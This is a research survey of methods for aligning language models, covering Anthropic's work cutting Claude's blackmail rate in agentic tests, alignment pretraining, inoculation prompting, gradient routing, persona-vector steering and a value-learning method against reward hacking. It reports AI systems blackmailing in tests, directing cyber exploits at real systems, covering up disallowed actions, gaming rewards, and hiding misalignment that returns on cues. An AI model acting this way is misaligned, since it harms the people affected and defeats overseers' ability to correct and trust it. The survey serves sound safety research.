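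They then had Claude write its answers with an extra instruction in the prompts, for example to operate openly and leave final decisions to people, and deleted that instruction before training. Claude resisted temptation in these transcripts too, but wrote more about its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with roughly three times as much data. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner had used the same procedure when they made GPT-4o-mini cheat more by training it on honest programs. In both cases, the final actions were correct, and the model seems to have learned from the reasoning around them.

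These low rates are hard to interpret because the models had been trained on cases similar to the test. That training did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated audit, which covers many kinds of misbehavior. Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases. Those two models differ in other ways, so the audit of the experimental models is better evidence than this comparison.

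### Advice, a constitution and stories

The most effective data were ordinary conversations in which Claude has no tools and the user, rather than Claude, faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asks Claude for advice. Claude gives a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of cases like the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on the audit.

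Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. They think training on the advice works because it teaches the reasons for good behavior as well as the behavior. The rewriting result fits this explanation, but rewriting may change what Claude advises as well as the reasons it gives, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

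Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents before fine-tuning them for conversation. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Many described difficult everyday conversations and narrated what the AI was thinking.

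Models learned the constitution better from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents, and learns how to use those facts from conversations. A conversation in which the assistant asserts something new might therefore teach the model to make things up. But the documents did not make the model identify completely with the character they described. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself.

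The improvement from documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behavior. This matters because the chisel view requires early training to have effects that later training doesn't erase.

All these results fit the researchers' account of why Claude blackmailed people. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so it taught the model little about how to act in a test that provided them. The model seems to have treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and drawn on what it had learned about AIs from such stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. More varied training situations helped, even when the variation seemed irrelevant. Reinforcement learning on harmful requests reduced misbehavior on the tests somewhat more when researchers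 added more complex system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed.

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game rewards in tasks that encourage it. Those tasks still need better rewards or one of the remedies for flawed rewards.

### How far the training generalizes

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work internally, gave a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

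This is compatible with the results on advice. Training on cases like the test is an example of the failure Lindsey describes, while the advice data is an exception that Kutasov and colleagues found after trying many datasets. It is easier to find a dataset that generalizes than to predict which ones will. Lindsey's statement is a judgment from experience rather than the result of a single experiment, but it covers more than a few tests. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

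He adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This could become a problem for training on good reasons, because the reasons in the advice data are explanations that Claude gives to users. A model might learn to give admirable explanations while unwritten computations determine its actions. The falling blackmail rates are some evidence against this, since blackmail is an action, but they cover only a few situations.

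Rewarding good behavior directly has also had uneven results. OpenAI found that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its behavior on several other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this with their own scenarios, because the details of OpenAI's were unknown. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, which after 100 steps of GRPO improved in subjects left out of its training and became harder to push into a bad character. The results were much weaker with two newer open models, which they suspect needed better data or had less room to improve.

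Training on harmless data can also hide misalignment. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed emergent misalignment by training a model on about 200 harmless examples. However, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that Dubiński and colleagues found such training can leave misalignment that returns in response to a contextual cue. Mixing harmless examples into the flawed data from the start can have the same result.

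### What a model reads about AI

Developers can also act before fine-tuning begins. The starting weights determined the outcome in the two-weight network described earlier, and a language model's weights at the start of fine-tuning depend on its pretraining text, which includes a lot about AIs that deceive people or seize power. Turner warned in 2025 that models might come to behave like the AIs described in their training data, which he called self-fulfilling misalignment. Alignment pretraining tries to use the same effect for good by choosing which text about AI a model is trained on.

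In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AIs behaved well when the stakes were high, and in the other's they behaved badly. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. The table gives the share of bad choices before any fine-tuning.

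| What the model read | Questions used to write the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so ordinary text had produced only a slight preference for the good one. The researchers had generated nearly 3,000 good documents for each question in the first column, so that column tests the model on something close to its training data. The second column is better evidence, because no documents were based on its questions. In both columns, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

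The benefit remained after all four models went through the same fine-tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model whose pretraining included documents about good AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

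After fine-tuning, the model that had been trained on text about bad AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. This doesn't fit the simple idea that models come to resemble the AIs described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on many examples of bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in later training.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI found much less benefit when it tried the same documents on a larger scale. It used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents about good AIs, one on the same number about bad AIs, and one on neither. All three then learned to reason about math, code and other questions, without any safety training.

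On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues had used, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In seven tests of ordinary conversation, neither of the two copies trained on the documents did worse than the third copy, and the two scored about the same on five of the tests. The copy trained on documents about good AIs did better on a blackmail test, while the one trained on documents about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for people's well-being. When the models worked as agents, using tools to complete tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

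OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment, whatever the AIs in them did, may have made the issue more salient to the models. This would explain why both kinds of document helped in conversation. Tice and colleagues give a similar explanation for their odd result.

The contrast with Anthropic's results could have several causes. Anthropic's documents described a character and its reasons, while those in OpenAI's experiment showed AIs choosing between actions in scenarios built around test questions. Anthropic also trained its model in harmless behavior afterward, and the documents seemed to make that training more effective. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. Neither team tested these differences separately. The experiments support using selected documents to supplement later alignment training, but give little reason to expect the documents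 to work alone.

### Combining pretraining with changed prompts

In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strongly worded inoculation prompt worked about as well on two alignment-pretrained models as on one trained on unfiltered text. The two methods might have interfered, since alignment pretraining teaches a model that AIs behave well, while inoculation prompting asks it to behave badly during training. Fine-tuning the three 6.9-billion-parameter models on flawed data without inoculation made 6.6% to 7.3% of their answers misaligned. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was 0.2% to 0.3%.

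The statistical test showed that inoculation's effect on the two kinds of model differed by less than 3 percentage points. That margin is fairly wide when the whole effect is about 7 points, but the nearly identical final rates make it unlikely that the methods seriously interfere with each other. But they also didn't add much to each other in this test. Without inoculation, the three models had almost the same rate of misalignment, so alignment pretraining seems to have given little protection against flawed fine-tuning data.

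The experiment also gives some evidence that inoculation does more than tie bad behavior to a cue. Prompts that asked for the trait protected better than irrelevant ones, and some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If the prompt were only a trigger, its presence should have removed the protection.

Cues can still increase misalignment when inoculation is moved to an earlier stage. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies it during midtraining, the stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, using prompts built around an invented token. On tests similar to the training data, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 without a cue and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine. On less similar tests, the cue raised the score from 0.17 to 0.37. References to a sandbox or a simulation also raised it, and even a prompt with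 the opposite meaning often did.

### Confining a capability to part of a network

Ordinary training lets every example change any weight that affects the loss. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues, including Turner, proposed restricting this. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes masks that depend on the data and block or weaken parts of the gradient as it passes backward through the network. In the simplest case, the update becomes

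new θ = old θ − η m(x) ∇L(θ)

where m(x) is a list with one number for each weight, usually 1 or 0, and the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A weight with a 0 doesn't learn from example x. The network still uses that weight to compute its answer, because the mask affects only the update.

In the two-weight network, any weights that sum to 1 give zero loss. Ordinary training from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), but if a mask blocks all changes to w₁, training ends at (0, 1). If the designers then delete w₂, the first network still outputs 0.5, while the second outputs 0 and has lost everything it learned from these examples.

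Designers could route text about dangerous viruses to one part of a language model and later delete that part. Cloud and colleagues removed knowledge from a language model in this way, and they also used routing to separate two behaviors of a simple reinforcement learner. The loss does not depend on where the network stores knowledge, so this is an especially clear case of designers controlling a network's circuits without changing its objective.

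The method depends on recognizing the relevant data, though it can tolerate some mistakes. Suppose the designers of the two-weight network fail to mask a random tenth of the examples. With a small learning rate, w₂ changes about ten times as much as w₁, so training ends near (0.09, 0.91). Once w₂ produces most of the correct output, little error is left for w₁ to learn from. Deleting w₂ then leaves an output of only 0.09. In a real network, however, related data might build some of the same knowledge in other weights. For example, data on ordinary biology might teach them things that also help with dangerous viruses.

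In 2026, Anthropic described a method of isolating dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful applications, in modules that developers can switch on or off. Goals are likely to be harder to isolate. Developers can find documents about viruses by subject, but an answer that teaches a model to please its grader may look the same as one that teaches it to help the user.

### Supplying a trait during training

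Another method changes the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it runs. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, including Lindsey, described a way to find persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To find one for sycophancy, they prompted the model to flatter users, then prompted it not to, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes it more sycophantic, and subtracting the vector makes it less so.

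In preventative steering, developers add the vector for a bad trait during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterward. As in inoculation prompting, this makes training less likely to build the trait into the weights. Developers can also subtract the vector after the model has learned the trait, but this tends to make the model less capable.

Suppose the strength of a trait in a model's answers is w + v, where w comes from the weights and v from steering. The training answers show the trait at a strength of 1, and the loss is (w + v − 1)². Without steering, training raises w from 0 to 1. If v is 1, the loss is already zero, so w stays at 0, and the trait disappears when the developers remove v. If v is 0.6, w rises to 0.4. If v is 1.5, w falls to −0.5, because training changes the weights to counteract the excess.

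Chen and colleagues reported that preventative steering limited the growth of malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up in models trained on flawed data. It also preserved general ability better than subtracting the vectors after training. Steering doesn't depend on the model's willingness to follow an instruction, as prompting does. But developers still have to know which trait to look for, and a single vector may not capture everything the model learns from the data.

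Steering may also have its own version of the cue problem. In inoculated models, suppressed behavior came back most strongly when a prompt put the model in an internal state like the one during training. If steering works similarly, a prompt that happened to push the activations in the same direction as the steering did might bring the trait back.

### Forecasting what an experience would teach

Turner expected that a sufficiently reflective agent would foresee when an update might weaken its values and would try to avoid it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, build a simple form of this foresight into the learning algorithm. Their method works with agents that, like Q-learning agents, estimate future reward and learn from a stored collection of experiences. Each experience records a situation, an action,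 the reward and the next situation. Before the agent stores a new one, the program does the following:

1. It copies the agent and trains the copy for a fixed number of steps on the stored experiences.
2. It trains a second copy for the same number of steps with the new experience added.
3. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores the results by the original agent's current estimates.
4. It keeps the new experience only if the second copy scores at least as well as the first.

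The score for a predicted series of n actions is

R̂₀ + γR̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ̂ₙ

where each R̂ is the agent's prediction of the reward for one action, Q̂ₙ is its estimate of all the reward after that, and γ is the usual discount. The program does not use the rewards that the grader would actually give. It also keeps the estimates fixed during the comparison, so the new experience can't change the standard that decides whether to accept it.

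In one small game, an agent's task was to move a box upward. The agent first learned in a safe version of the game, and the researchers then added a bonus cell at the bottom that gave an unearned reward of 5. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent learned to exploit this cell, moving the box down. The new method predicted that learning from the bonus would produce a policy that moved the box down. The agent's existing estimates rated that policy poorly, so the method discarded the experience. When the researchers put the bonus at the top, where collecting it didn't interfere with the task, the method accepted every experience.

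Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four such games and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In all seven, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while agents trained with ordinary learning exploited the flaws. On the robot tasks, the method took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long to train.

The program had to look far enough ahead. When it compared policies before and after a single update, it did not reliably prevent cheating, because an agent's behavior changes only after its estimates have begun to favor the new behavior, and by then those estimates are no longer a useful check. Discarding suspicious experiences worked better than replacing their rewards with a large penalty, because the penalties accumulated in the stored data and kept the forecasts from showing where the cheating would lead.

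The researchers prove that if the agent's estimate of each policy's score is within ε of the true value, accepting an experience can't make the forecast policy more than 2ε worse than leaving it out. For example, if the estimates can be wrong by 3 points, one policy may seem 3 points better than it is and the other 3 points worse, so the method could miss a true loss of up to 6 points. This limit applies to each decision separately, and an agent makes many of them.

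Much of the benefit came from the experiences the agents started with. When the researchers skipped the forecasts and trained each agent on its early predictions of reward, it matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In the other two, mistakes in those predictions led to poor results and, in one task, to cheating. Without initial training on experiences free of cheating, the full method did no better than ordinary learning in the box game, but 300 steps of such training were enough.

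An agent that protects its current values will also protect bad ones. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI used to illustrate a faulty reward, an agent repeatedly collected boosts instead of following the course. If an agent's early experiences had taught it to value the boosts, the new method would accept every experience that made it better at collecting them.

An agent also needs an accurate model of what its actions do. In one of the games, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The method prevented cheating only when the researchers gave the agent a model of the game that tracked which tomatoes were actually watered.
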